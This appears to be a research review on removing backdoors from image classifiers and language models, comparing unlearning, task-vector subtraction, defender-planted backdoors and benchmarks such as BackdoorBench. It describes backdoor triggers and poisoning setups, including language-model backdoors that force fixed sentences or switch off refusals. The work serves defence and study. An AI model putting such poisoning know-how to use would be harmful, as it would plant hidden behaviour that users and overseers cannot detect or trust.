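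This version of TBAR can't run on BadCLIP, because DECREE fails to detect that backdoor. Without a usable patch, the defender can't stamp the clean pictures or infer the target class, and so can't build a forget set. The clean-data methods in the comparison also failed against BadCLIP, so none of the repairs that Abdelraheem and colleagues tested would help a defender who faces this attack without real triggered examples.

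### Evidence that unlearning fails

TBAR's results contrast with those of Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned a training set, trained a model on it, gave an unlearning method all the poisoned examples as its forget set, and measured how much of the poison's effect remained. They tested eight methods, including gradient ascent, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 language model trained on film reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute. They judged success against a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

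None of the methods met that standard across the different attacks. On ResNet-18, whenever gradient ascent removed some of the poison's effect, it also reduced accuracy by well over 10%. Ordinary training on the remaining data did better against an attack meant to lower overall accuracy, raising it from 81.67% to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% of a retrained model. It usually failed against other kinds of poison.

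The only backdoor Pawelczyk and colleagues tested was in the language model, with the word "Disney" as its trigger. Their image experiments used other kinds of poisoning. In one attack, small changes to the training pictures made the model misclassify one particular, unaltered test picture. In another, they added random noise to training pictures and checked whether the trained model's gradients still correlated with that noise. This test can detect traces of the poisoned pictures even if they don't affect the model's answers, so it is a stricter standard than an ASR near zero.

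Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples may move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They may also move the weights in a direction orthogonal to those of clean examples, so training on clean data can't reverse the change. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations. The second is compatible with TBAR's hypothesis. If a backdoor lies in a separate direction, it is hard to remove by training on clean examples, but a defender who can estimate the direction from triggered examples can subtract it with little damage to the model.

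Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that model scale explains why gradient ascent worked on CLIP but not in these earlier tests. Previous studies had found that weight disentanglement becomes stronger as models and their training data grow, and stronger disentanglement could help gradient ascent as well as TBAR. They obtained better trade-offs on the larger ViT-L/14, which fits this explanation.

But size alone can't explain the difference, because gradient ascent also failed on the GPT-2 model, which had 355 million weights, more than twice as many as CLIP ViT-B/32. The kind of poison is probably another factor. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of their eight methods, had partly worked against BadNets in earlier work, and they attribute its failure in their own tests to more adversarial attacks. *MUBox* (2025), which evaluated unlearning methods on models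 including a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, also found that their success against poisoning varied significantly with the type and settings of the attack.

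## Tests of whether unlearning carries over to other datasets, models and triggers

Researchers often say a removal method works "across models" or "across datasets", phrases they use for three different tests. A good result on one test is weak evidence about the others.

Researchers most often test whether unlearning carries over by taking another backdoored network, collecting images for it and running the method from the start. Success shows that the method doesn't depend on some peculiarity of one network or dataset. But the defender saves no work, because every model still needs its own repair and, for many methods, its own images containing the trigger.

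A more demanding test is to subtract a removal vector computed on one model from the weights of another. If this repairs the second model, the backdoor must have changed the weights of both models in much the same way. Someone who had detected an attack once could then repair other victims' models without a new forget set.

Researchers can also remove one trigger and check whether a different trigger in the same model stops working. Such carryover would help most when the attacker's trigger is unknown, because a defender could plant a backdoor, remove it, and hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. This can work only if the two backdoors share some weights or activations.

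### Repeating activation-guided editing on eight models

Hsieh and colleagues repeated their activation-guided editing on five datasets and four network designs. The method edits only the second half of the layers, since the early ones detect general features such as edges. It has three steps:

1. Run the triggered pictures through the network and average the activations in each of the later layers.
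2. Reverse the sign of the averages and rescale them within each layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Multiply each weight by 0.5·a + 1, where a is the matching value from step 2.

If triggered pictures raise an activation to two standard deviations above its layer's average, a is −2 and the weight becomes 0. For an average activation, a is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The edit needs no training and took about a thousandth as long as retraining. A defender who doesn't have the trigger uses clean pictures in step 1.

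The table gives results, averaged over three runs, after the edit and the short round of training meant to restore the target class. Without the trigger, that training uses only clean pictures. The accuracies for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | ASR before | ASR after, trigger known | ASR after, trigger unknown | CA before | CA after, trigger known | CA after, trigger unknown |
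|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.99% | 0.41% | 67.3% | 98.98% | 97.77% | 97.31% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.53% | 9.79% | 23.09% | 70.5% | 59.87% | 61.83% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 93.84% | 4.13% | 20.3% | 63.06% | 60.42% | 60.83% |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 96.28% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.35% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 95.25% | 0.86% | 0.72% | 45.21% | 44.33% | 44.03% |
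| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 96.25% | 4.36% | 92.17% | 78.39% | 70.15% | 72.23% |
| EfficientNetV2-S, CIFAR-10 | 89.74% | 6.82% | 1.71% | 48.83% | 31.51% | 31.41% |
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 95.67% | 26.28% | 84.69% | 62.3% | 50.63% | 51.05% |

When the trigger was known, the attack success rate (ASR) ended below 10% in seven of the eight cases, but not all seven were successful repairs. On CINIC-10, clean accuracy (CA) was 53.08% after the edit, then fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, during the training meant to restore it. On TinyImageNet, the network still recognised only 4.14% of clean pictures from the target class.

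The results for VGG-16 with an unknown trigger are more worrying. Right after the edit, its ASR and its accuracy on the target class, "bird", were both 0%, so the attack failed because the network no longer predicted "bird" at all. Training on clean pictures restored both the class and the backdoor, with an ASR of 92.17%. The same happened with MobileNetV3. Checking clean accuracy would alert a defender to the collapse on CINIC-10 but not to the backdoor in VGG-16, whose CA after the repair looks acceptable.

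Hsieh and colleagues also tested the method on eight triggers with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Their score multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the accuracy compared with a retrained model. When the trigger was known, the method scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 on six patch triggers and one invisible trigger, but only 47 on Narcissus, the clean-label attack. When the trigger was unknown, the method scored 32 on Narcissus, while plain fine-tuning scored 67.

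Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, also found that removal depended on the attack. The method tested there projects the trigger's direction out of the network's features without changing the weights. Yu gave it ideal information, the features of the same images with and without the trigger, but on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 it worked mainly against BadNets. The ASR was still 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blend and 94.1% for SIG, which uses faint stripes as its trigger. Other methods have done better in their developers' own tests. *UPGP* (2026), for example, reports that ASR fell by an average of 96.34 percentage points across six attacks and two architectures, and that robust accuracy rose by 83.68 points.

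Even when the network and the attack stay the same, a removal method can fail because the defender's clean images differ from the training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that repairs needed good images from the original distribution and became significantly weaker with images from other sources. It proposes learning a transformation, guided by the backdoored model, that makes the substitute images more like the original ones. A test on five datasets may therefore overstate how well a method works if the clean images always come from the same dataset as the training data, as they did in the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues.

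### Repeating TBAR on a larger CLIP, ConvNeXt and DINO

Hsieh and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. TBAR, which estimates a backdoor's task vector from images containing the trigger and subtracts it, was first tested on a vision transformer, CLIP ViT-B/32. Abdelraheem and colleagues then tested it on three other networks, computing a new vector for each backdoored model.

One of the models tested was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network trained on captioned images in the same way as CLIP. TBAR reduced the ASR of Blend and WaNet to 0.04% or less on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and SUN397, while CA fell by about two to four points. BadNets was harder to remove, and its ASR was still 2.95% on CIFAR-100, 2.56% on ImageNet-1K and 5.11% on SUN397. The SUN397 model's CA also dropped from 76.99% to 67.48%. The paper's main text summarises these results as an ASR below 5% with modest drops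 in CA, which is slightly too favourable for BadNets on SUN397.

Another model was a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO, which learns from images without labels or captions. On CIFAR-100, the ASR of all three attacks fell from over 99% to 0.11% or less. CA dropped by about five points for Blend and WaNet, the two attacks for which the paper reports CA before the repair. TBAR evidently doesn't depend on CLIP's training with captions, although the original CLIP lost less accuracy on this dataset.

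The larger CLIP, ViT-L/14, gave the best results when the defender had the real trigger. TBAR reduced the ASR to below 0.2% for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BadCLIP. CA fell by less than one point for the first three and by about two for BadCLIP. The results were less even when the defender had to use DECREE's inverted patch as a substitute:

| Attack on ViT-L/14 | ASR before | CleanCLIP | TBAR, real trigger | TBAR, inverted trigger | Gradient ascent, inverted trigger |
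|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93% | 1.38% | 0.14% | 15.28% | 49.32% |
| Blend | 99.94% | 0.27% | 0.19% | 1.20% | 99.93% |
| WaNet | 99.80% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

After unlearning with the inverted trigger, BadNets still worked on 15.28% of images on ViT-L/14, compared with 0.33% on the smaller ViT-B/32. BadNets was the attack that survived, which is odd because it uses a patch and DECREE searches for patches. The search had not obviously failed, since it found a patch covering 1.94% of the image, while a clean ViT-L/14 needed one covering about 30%. A detector can therefore find a backdoor very clearly and still produce a trigger that is a poor substitute for the real one in unlearning.

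The stopping rule is another possible cause. Abdelraheem and colleagues aimed to keep 98% of the accuracy on ViT-L/14, whereas they had allowed it to fall to 90% on ViT-B/32. The repaired ViT-L/14 kept about 99%, so it seems they could have subtracted somewhat more. CleanCLIP left a much lower ASR in this case, but it lost about six points of CA, while TBAR lost less than one.

TBAR also worked on merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned networks. In the BadMerging attack, the attacker optimises a patch to survive merging. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR against this attack with two merging methods. It reduced the ASR to 0.14% for one and 0.05% for the other, while CA fell by about half a point. They again computed the vector with the attacker's own trigger.

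### Subtracting an ImageNet vector from other models

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested whether the vector itself carries over to other datasets. They backdoored a CLIP ViT-B/32 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, computed its TBAR vector, and subtracted it from CIFAR-100 and SUN397 classifiers that had been attacked in the same way. They repeated the test for each of three attacks: BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

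The vector holds one number for every weight in the image network, so it can only be subtracted from a network with the same number and arrangement of weights. This rules out subtracting a ViT-B/32 vector from a ConvNeXt or even a ViT-L/14. Even when the shapes match, if two networks started from different random weights, the neuron in a given position may detect fur in one and wheels in the other, and the subtraction would change unrelated things. Here all the classifiers were fine-tuned from the same public CLIP, and fine-tuning presumably left most neurons' roles unchanged. The test therefore covers transfer across datasets but not across architectures.

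A difference in the number of classes doesn't prevent transfer between datasets, because CLIP's image network has the same shape whether there are 100 classes or 1,000. The class names go through its text network, which stayed fixed.

The ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 models shared the trigger and the target class, "orange". The SUN397 model had the same trigger but a different target, "river". The last two columns repeat the results for vectors computed on the receiving dataset itself, averaged over four runs on models with nearly the same accuracy before the repair.

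| Receiving model | CA before | CA, ImageNet vector | ASR before | ASR, ImageNet vector | CA, own vector | ASR, own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 88.82% | 84.59% | 99.93% | 0.02% | 85.61% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100, Blend | 88.78% | 84.49% | 99.98% | 0.48% | 85.17% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 88.78% | 87.43% | 99.80% | 0.53% | 87.61% | 0.04% |
| SUN397, BadNets | 74.76% | 69.29% | 91.20% | 0.99% | 70.68% | 1.25% |
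| SUN397, Blend | 74.81% | 62.91% | 99.85% | 5.08% | 73.36% | 0.00% |
| SUN397, WaNet | 74.91% | 73.84% | 99.80% | 1.72% | 73.31% | 0.00% |

The borrowed vector did almost as well as the model's own in five of the six cases. The exception was Blend on SUN397, where the borrowed vector left some of the backdoor in place (ASR was 5.08%) and lowered CA by about 12 points, or nearly a sixth of the correct answers. The model's own vector lowered CA by little more than one point.

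The transfer to SUN397 is surprising, because a vector that only encoded a link between the trigger and "orange" should have little effect on a model where the trigger leads to "river". Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that standard attacks produce a consistent pattern that isn't tied to a dataset or a label. The network may first detect the trigger and then move the embedding toward the target. Detection could be the same in all three models, and without it the second step wouldn't happen. The weaker result for Blend on SUN397 suggests that the target may still matter, but the dataset changed too, so the test can't separate their effects. Poisoning a CIFAR-100 model toward a class other than "orange" would test the effect of the target alone.

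The experiment also lacks a control with an unrelated trigger, in both the main text and the appendix. Abdelraheem and colleagues could have subtracted the WaNet vector from the SUN397 model with the BadNets backdoor. If the ASR had stayed near 91%, the vector would be specific to its trigger, as they assume. If it had dropped too, almost any backdoor vector might work, which would help defenders even more but need a different explanation. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would also be a useful control, since a backdoor could simply be more fragile than ordinary classification.

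A defender who borrows a vector still has to decide how much of it to subtract. Measuring the ASR on the receiving model to decide this requires some triggered images, though far fewer than a forget set of 2,000. Borrowing a vector suits a defender who knows that one attacker has used one trigger on many models derived from the same original. ProtoPurify, a method for language models (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is intended for broader use. It builds a pool of backdoor vectors in advance from clean and backdoored models, and a service could reuse this pool to repair many customers' models without knowing their triggers.

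### Planting a white square to remove another trigger

Pawlak and colleagues tested whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by subtracting a known one. In their model-merging setup, ten people, including one attacker, fine-tune the same CLIP model for the same task, and someone averages the results to get a better model.

An ordinary BadNets backdoor barely survives when its model is averaged with nine clean ones, because they dilute it. In tests on ViT-B/32, its attack success rate (ASR) after merging was below 0.3%. BadMerging survives better because its patch exploits a weakness in the original CLIP that all ten models inherit.

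The defence, Injection BV Subtraction (BV stands for "backdoor vector"), subtracts the backdoor vector of a white square, which the defender computes from two fine-tuned copies of CLIP, one clean and one with the square as its trigger:

θ_defended = θ_merged − λ·(θ_square − θ_clean)

where λ sets the strength of the defence. None of this requires the attacker's trigger, target class or dataset. Pawlak and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for the results below. On ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt the ordinary attack had already lost most of its force in merging, so those rows show a strengthened version that combines five backdoor vectors.

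| Network and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 27.29% | 11.10% | 89.74% | 89.06% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 84.01% | 50.74% | 85.91% | 85.20% |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-100 (strengthened) | 32.21% | 1.06% | 93.42% | 92.47% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-100 (strengthened) | 94.10% | 56.79% | 91.01% | 90.89% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-100 (strengthened) | 100.00% | 96.99% | 90.62% | 90.13% |
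| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-100 (strengthened) | 99.99% | 72.98% | 88.63% | 88.37% |

Unlearning partly carries over from the white square to the optimised patch. The ASR fell in every row while CA fell by a point or less, so the subtraction wasn't simply damaging the model. But only the result for ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-100 would count as a removal. When Pawlak and colleagues combined four backdoor vectors in an attack on ViT-B/32, the ASR on ImageNet-100 only fell from 99.93% to 99.09%, so the method provided no real defence. They call it a simple baseline and not a final solution. In tests by Abdelraheem and colleagues, TBAR removed BadMerging almost completely. Their merged models were different, but the main reason for the better result is probably that TBAR had the real trigger.

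Pawlak and colleagues attribute the partial success to a structure that many backdoors share. They also added pairs of backdoor vectors to a clean model and measured how much one strengthened the other. The effect was strong when the two patches differed only in their position or in the random seed used to make them, and weaker when the backdoors had different target classes or came from different tasks. A BadNets vector strengthened BadMerging, but not the other way round. A defender who plants a backdoor therefore can't count on it resembling the attacker's, especially without knowing the target class.

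There is also some direct evidence that removing the wrong shortcut leaves the backdoor in place. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a trigger for a suspected target class, then trains a small set of added weights to suppress it. This destroyed the backdoor when the suspected class was the true target but left the ASR intact when it was a decoy, and the method uses this difference to confirm which class the attacker chose. The result doesn't contradict Pawlak and colleagues, because the edits are deliberately small and the decoy was not a planted backdoor, but it does make it less likely that removing just any shortcut is enough.

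### BPO and a backdoor that stayed

Backdoor purification via overwriting (BPO), which Huang, Wang and colleagues published in 2026, also has the defender plant a backdoor and then remove it. BPO trains the suspect model itself in two stages rather than subtracting a vector. The first stage teaches the model to respond to the defender's trigger. The second trains it to answer correctly despite that trigger, and also uses clean examples and a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them toward zero. The hope is that the attacker's backdoor uses some of the same weights, so that overwriting and correcting them disables it too.

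BPO was designed for image classifiers. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, adapted it to a search retriever, a model that picks documents for a language model to read before answering a question. Their retriever had a backdoor that made it return an unhelpful document whenever a question contained the trigger. Using 27,500 clean examples, they trained the retriever for five epochs to plant the defender's backdoor, then for up to ten epochs to remove it. In one version, the defender's trigger made the retriever return the same document for every question, and in another it made the retriever return a different wrong document for each question.

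In the single-document version, they checked the defender's backdoor on 512 training examples. It won 100% of the time after planting and 0% after removal, so the procedure did exactly what it was supposed to do with its own trigger. The original backdoor was still there. Xu, Hua and Xiao measured it by the F1 score of the final answers, which counts the words they share with the correct ones. These are the scores at the checkpoints they report:

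| Question set | Model | F1, clean questions | F1, triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before BPO | 57.04% | 28.07% |
| HotpotQA | BPO, different documents | 53.64% | 27.54% |
| HotpotQA | BPO, single document | 55.96% | 25.99% |
| TriviaQA | Before BPO | 71.15% | 48.67% |
| TriviaQA | BPO, different documents | 70.64% | 47.72% |
| TriviaQA | BPO, single document | 70.99% | 47.97% |

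Scores on triggered questions fell slightly, whereas a successful repair would have raised them to about the level of the clean ones. Longer unlearning didn't consistently help. Xu, Hua and Xiao leave a better adaptation to future work, and a failure on retrievers is weak evidence of how well BPO works on the image classifiers it was made for. The result still matters for anyone who uses this kind of defence, because they can test only their own trigger, and here that test gave a perfect score while the attacker's backdoor still worked.

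### Removing one of eight backdoors from a language model

The most systematic test of whether removing one trigger removes others was done on language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors at once. Two switched the output to French or German, two made the model describe something positive or negative, two forced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was three unusual words in sequence, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

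They then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting one trigger into 1% of the samples and following it with the text's normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. They also ran a control missing from TBAR's transfer experiment, training on the same kind of text without triggers. All the backdoors still worked after the control run, so the effects of the other runs do not come from the model gradually forgetting its backdoors.

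On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Removing "BOB" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent. Removing backdoors from other classes left their average ASR close to 100%, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suspect that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style. An image backdoor with a single target class seems more like a fixed sentence than a change of language, so if the comparison holds, it would be one of the harder cases.

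To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues compared what each one did inside the model. For every attention head and feed-forward block ℓ, they measured the average shift d(ℓ) in its activation on text ending in a given trigger. The distance between two removals i and j is

CASD(i, j) = Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

One study measured the distance between each removal and the one that targeted the trigger directly. The smaller the distance, the lower the trigger's remaining attack success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

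This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small distance could be a result of the backdoor's removal rather than its cause. The activations come from the last word of the trigger, just before the model would start the backdoor behavior, such as switching languages. If a model no longer reacts to the trigger, for whatever reason, its activations there will probably resemble those of any other model that doesn't react. The distance also doesn't help predict which unknown backdoors a removal will affect, because computing it requires the trigger.

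The Gaperon models come closest to a defender's real situation because their French and German backdoors date from their original training, while Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Removing the newer lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of the older language backdoors. Bouger and colleagues propose using this effect as a defense by planting backdoors and then removing them, either while a model is being built, as a kind of vaccination, or afterward in a suspect model.

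Two other groups have built defences for language models on the same idea. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones, and report that this works across different types of backdoor. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, argue that backdoors with the same purpose are likely to share mechanisms even if their triggers are very different. For example, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests must switch off its refusals, whether the trigger is a word or a style of writing. By this reasoning, a defender who guesses the attacker's purpose doesn't need to guess the trigger.

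The experiments by Bouger and colleagues can't show whether the trigger's form matters, because all eight triggers had the same form. The researchers point out that the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words. Similarly, an image model that learned to ignore small square patches would resist many versions of BadNets, but there would be no reason to expect it to resist a trigger that warps the image.

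## Benchmarks that run many defences on many models and datasets

A transfer test usually changes one or two things at a time, and the people who run it often invented the method being tested. Benchmark builders collect attacks and defences from many papers and run them against each other on several networks and datasets. This can show whether a repair that worked for its inventors also works elsewhere, although the result depends on how well the shared settings suit each method.

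### BackdoorBench and its 11,492 pairs

Much of this research uses BackdoorBench as a common test bed. TrojanZoo came earlier, with 8 attacks and 14 defences, and Wu and colleagues, who created BackdoorBench, name it as the most similar benchmark.

A run starts with a clean dataset, an attack and a poisoning rate. The program poisons the data and trains a network on it with basic settings. For attacks that control the training, such as WaNet and Input-Aware, it runs the attacker's training procedure instead. The program then gives a repair method the trained model and a small set of clean pictures, and measures the repaired model's attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy (CA) and robust accuracy. Anyone can download the poisoned pictures and the backdoored models, so new defences can be tested on the same backdoors as old ones.

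The first version, from 2022, ran 8 attacks against 9 defences on four datasets and five networks, at five poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues give the total as 8,000 pairs, which fits if the runs without a defence count as a tenth defence. The collection had grown to 16 attacks and 27 defences by January 2024, and to 20 attacks and 32 defences by July.

The published evaluation covers 12 of those attacks and 16 of the defences, on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and TinyImageNet) and four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16). It contains 11,492 of the 15,360 pairs in a complete grid, so about a quarter are missing. Some are impossible, such as those that need a clean-label attack to poison 10% of CIFAR-100. Others may not run, because ANP and two other pruning methods rely on batch-normalisation layers, which a standard vision transformer doesn't have.

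### How dataset, network and poisoning rate change the results

Most defences in BackdoorBench reduced the attack success rate without a large loss of clean accuracy. They generally worked well against BadNets, but Blend, an equally old attack, remained difficult to defend against on all four datasets.

The defence effectiveness rate, which combines the changes in ASR and CA, was much lower for most defences on TinyImageNet than on the three other datasets. One possible reason is that the defender had fewer pictures of each class. Five per cent of the training set is 250 pictures per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on TinyImageNet. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 also gives 25 per class and its results did not drop in the same way.

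When there were more classes, repaired models also gave a larger share of triggered pictures a label that was neither the target nor the correct one. This share, which is 100% minus the sum of ASR and robust accuracy, rose from CIFAR-10 through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet.

The network architecture affects the attack as well as the defence. Wu and colleagues found that, even without a defence, WaNet and two other attacks whose triggers depend on the image were generally weaker on VGG-19 than on networks with shortcut connections. They suspect that shortcuts amplify the backdoor's signal as it passes through the layers. A low ASR after a repair on VGG-19 may therefore be partly due to a weak attack.

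Surprisingly, poisoning more pictures sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. For plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse's repair step, the ASR tended to rise at first and then fall sharply as the poisoning rate increased. For methods that filter out suspicious training pictures, it mostly rose, since more poisoned pictures slipped through.

Wu and colleagues studied a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 to find the reason. The backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the defender's clean pictures at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. They argue that the model poisoned at 10% had more left to learn, so fine-tuning changed its weights more and disturbed the backdoor. There may be a simpler explanation for this attack. Poisoning 10% of the training set marks every picture in the target class, so the network was trained on no unmarked pictures of that class, and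 fine-tuning had to teach it the class almost from scratch. That would not explain the same pattern in attacks that change the labels.

### 122,236 runs with less clean data

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) extended BackdoorBench to test repairs more thoroughly. They ran 16 repair methods against 8 attacks, on three datasets and four convolutional networks, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They also varied the number of clean pictures per class (2, 10 or 100) and repeated each setting with ten random selections, for 122,236 runs in total. On CIFAR-10, the defender therefore had 20, 100 or 1,000 clean pictures, compared with 2,500 in BackdoorBench.

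Newer methods mostly failed to beat the ones from 2018. No pruning method had a better overall median result than Fine-Pruning. Among the methods that retrain the weights, only SAU and FT-SAM improved on plain fine-tuning. FT-SAM looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly. Both methods had a lower median ASR and restored more correct labels than plain fine-tuning, but lost somewhat more CA. NAD was about as good as plain fine-tuning, and I-BAU was worse on all three measures.

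SAU and FT-SAM may have had an advantage, because members of the group that built BackdoorBench invented both and probably developed their default settings on much the same attacks and networks. But the group also invented NPD, which adds a small filtering layer to the network, and NPD did not beat Fine-Pruning.

The retraining methods generally lost much more accuracy when they had fewer clean pictures, while most pruning methods were less affected. A pruning method only chooses which neurons to keep, so it has less opportunity to overfit a few pictures. SAU gave the most consistent results across the four networks, whereas ANP's median ASR rose noticeably on MobileNet.

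These experiments also help separate the effect of the dataset from that of the number of clean pictures. Dunnett and colleagues gave the defender the same number per class on every dataset, but most of the better methods restored fewer correct labels on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and fewer still on TinyImageNet. ANP, FT-SAM, NPD and SAU also left a higher ASR on the harder datasets.

They disagree with Wu and colleagues about the poisoning rate, which made little difference to most methods in their own tests, although a low rate did affect FT-SAM. The two results may be compatible, because Wu and colleagues looked at individual attacks on one network and one dataset, and a sharp change in a few attacks can disappear in a median over hundreds of settings.

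All of these datasets are tidier than what a company might collect. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *BackdoorMBTI*, a benchmark for images, text and sound that can add poor-quality data and wrong labels. They found that this noise hardly affected the attacks and helped the defences. Tidy data may therefore make some defences look slightly worse than they would be in practice, but the benchmark includes only seven defences.

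### What 183 papers tested

BackdoorBench shows how much the choice of dataset and attack matters. Abad and colleagues surveyed the choices researchers made in 181 defence papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus the papers on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, two defences that researchers often use for comparison.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The paper's conclusion says that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its introduction doesn't include the "only". Most papers used three datasets, so the claim without "only" is safer.

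The attacks were also mostly old and simple. BadNets and Blend were the most common, and the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor against it. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). About 80% of the papers came with code, but only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

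These figures show that most of the defences were published without results on harder tests, not that they fail those tests. Abad and colleagues therefore ran some of the tests themselves.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with default settings

The experiments used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, ViT-B/16 and DenseNet-121). DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The five attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern computed to fool networks even without poisoning. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with further runs on models that had no backdoor. In all, 2,798 runs succeeded.

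The paper counts 16 defences in some places and 15 in others, but it lists 16. Three of those, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, appear only in a separate detection test. The others act at different stages. Metasift selects training pictures that it classifies as clean before training starts. PDB and Trap and Replace change the training itself. PDB plants a backdoor of the defender's own, while Trap and Replace makes the attacker's backdoor form in a small part of the network and then replaces that part. The paper classes NAD, I-BAU and AIBD, which uses adversarial examples, as post-training methods.

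The table shows results at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 CA | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K CA | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Repairs the model | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | Repairs the model | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| AIBD | Repairs the model | 2.8% | 17.4% | Not finished | Not finished |
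| PDB | Changes the training | 62.2% | 22.0% | Not finished | Not finished |
| Trap and Replace | Changes the training | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Metasift | Filters the training data | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| BadExpert | Flags triggered pictures | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Scale-Up | Flags triggered pictures | 61.2% | 78.0% | 19.0% | 87.1% |

NAD and PDB did best on CIFAR-100. Without a defence, the four attacks that can reach a 5% poisoning rate on this dataset had an average ASR of about 75% over all rates. With NAD, their average ASR at the 5% rate was 20.5%. Nearly all of this must come from attacks other than the simpler patch and overlay triggers, because Abad and colleagues report that NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of those triggers to 1% or less. The 5% figures exclude Narcissus because a clean-label attack can't exceed a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. At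 1%, where Narcissus is included, NAD's average ASR was 33.2%, so the drop to 20.5% can't be attributed to the poisoning rate alone.

NAD succeeded, but it also lowered accuracy. The four networks averaged 79.9% on CIFAR-100 when nobody had attacked them, and NAD reduced this to 68.3%. A defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore lose accuracy on the clean ones too.

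On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence with both a low ASR and a high CA. Its CA was about 71%, roughly what the four networks reached without any attack or defence. On CIFAR-100 its CA was only about 12%, so no defence in the comparison did well on both datasets. Metasift also works on the training data, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

Only two post-training repairs, NAD and I-BAU, produced results on ImageNet-1K, and neither passed. AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 2% there even without a defence, so only BadNets, Blend and WaNet were meaningful tests.

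After NAD, CA was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The attack success rate of 50% was the same for models that had never had a backdoor, so it can't be a sign that a backdoor survived. Most likely, each repaired network assigned nearly every image to a single class, which was the target class in about half of the runs. NAD destroyed these networks, so the experiment can't show whether it would also have removed the backdoor.

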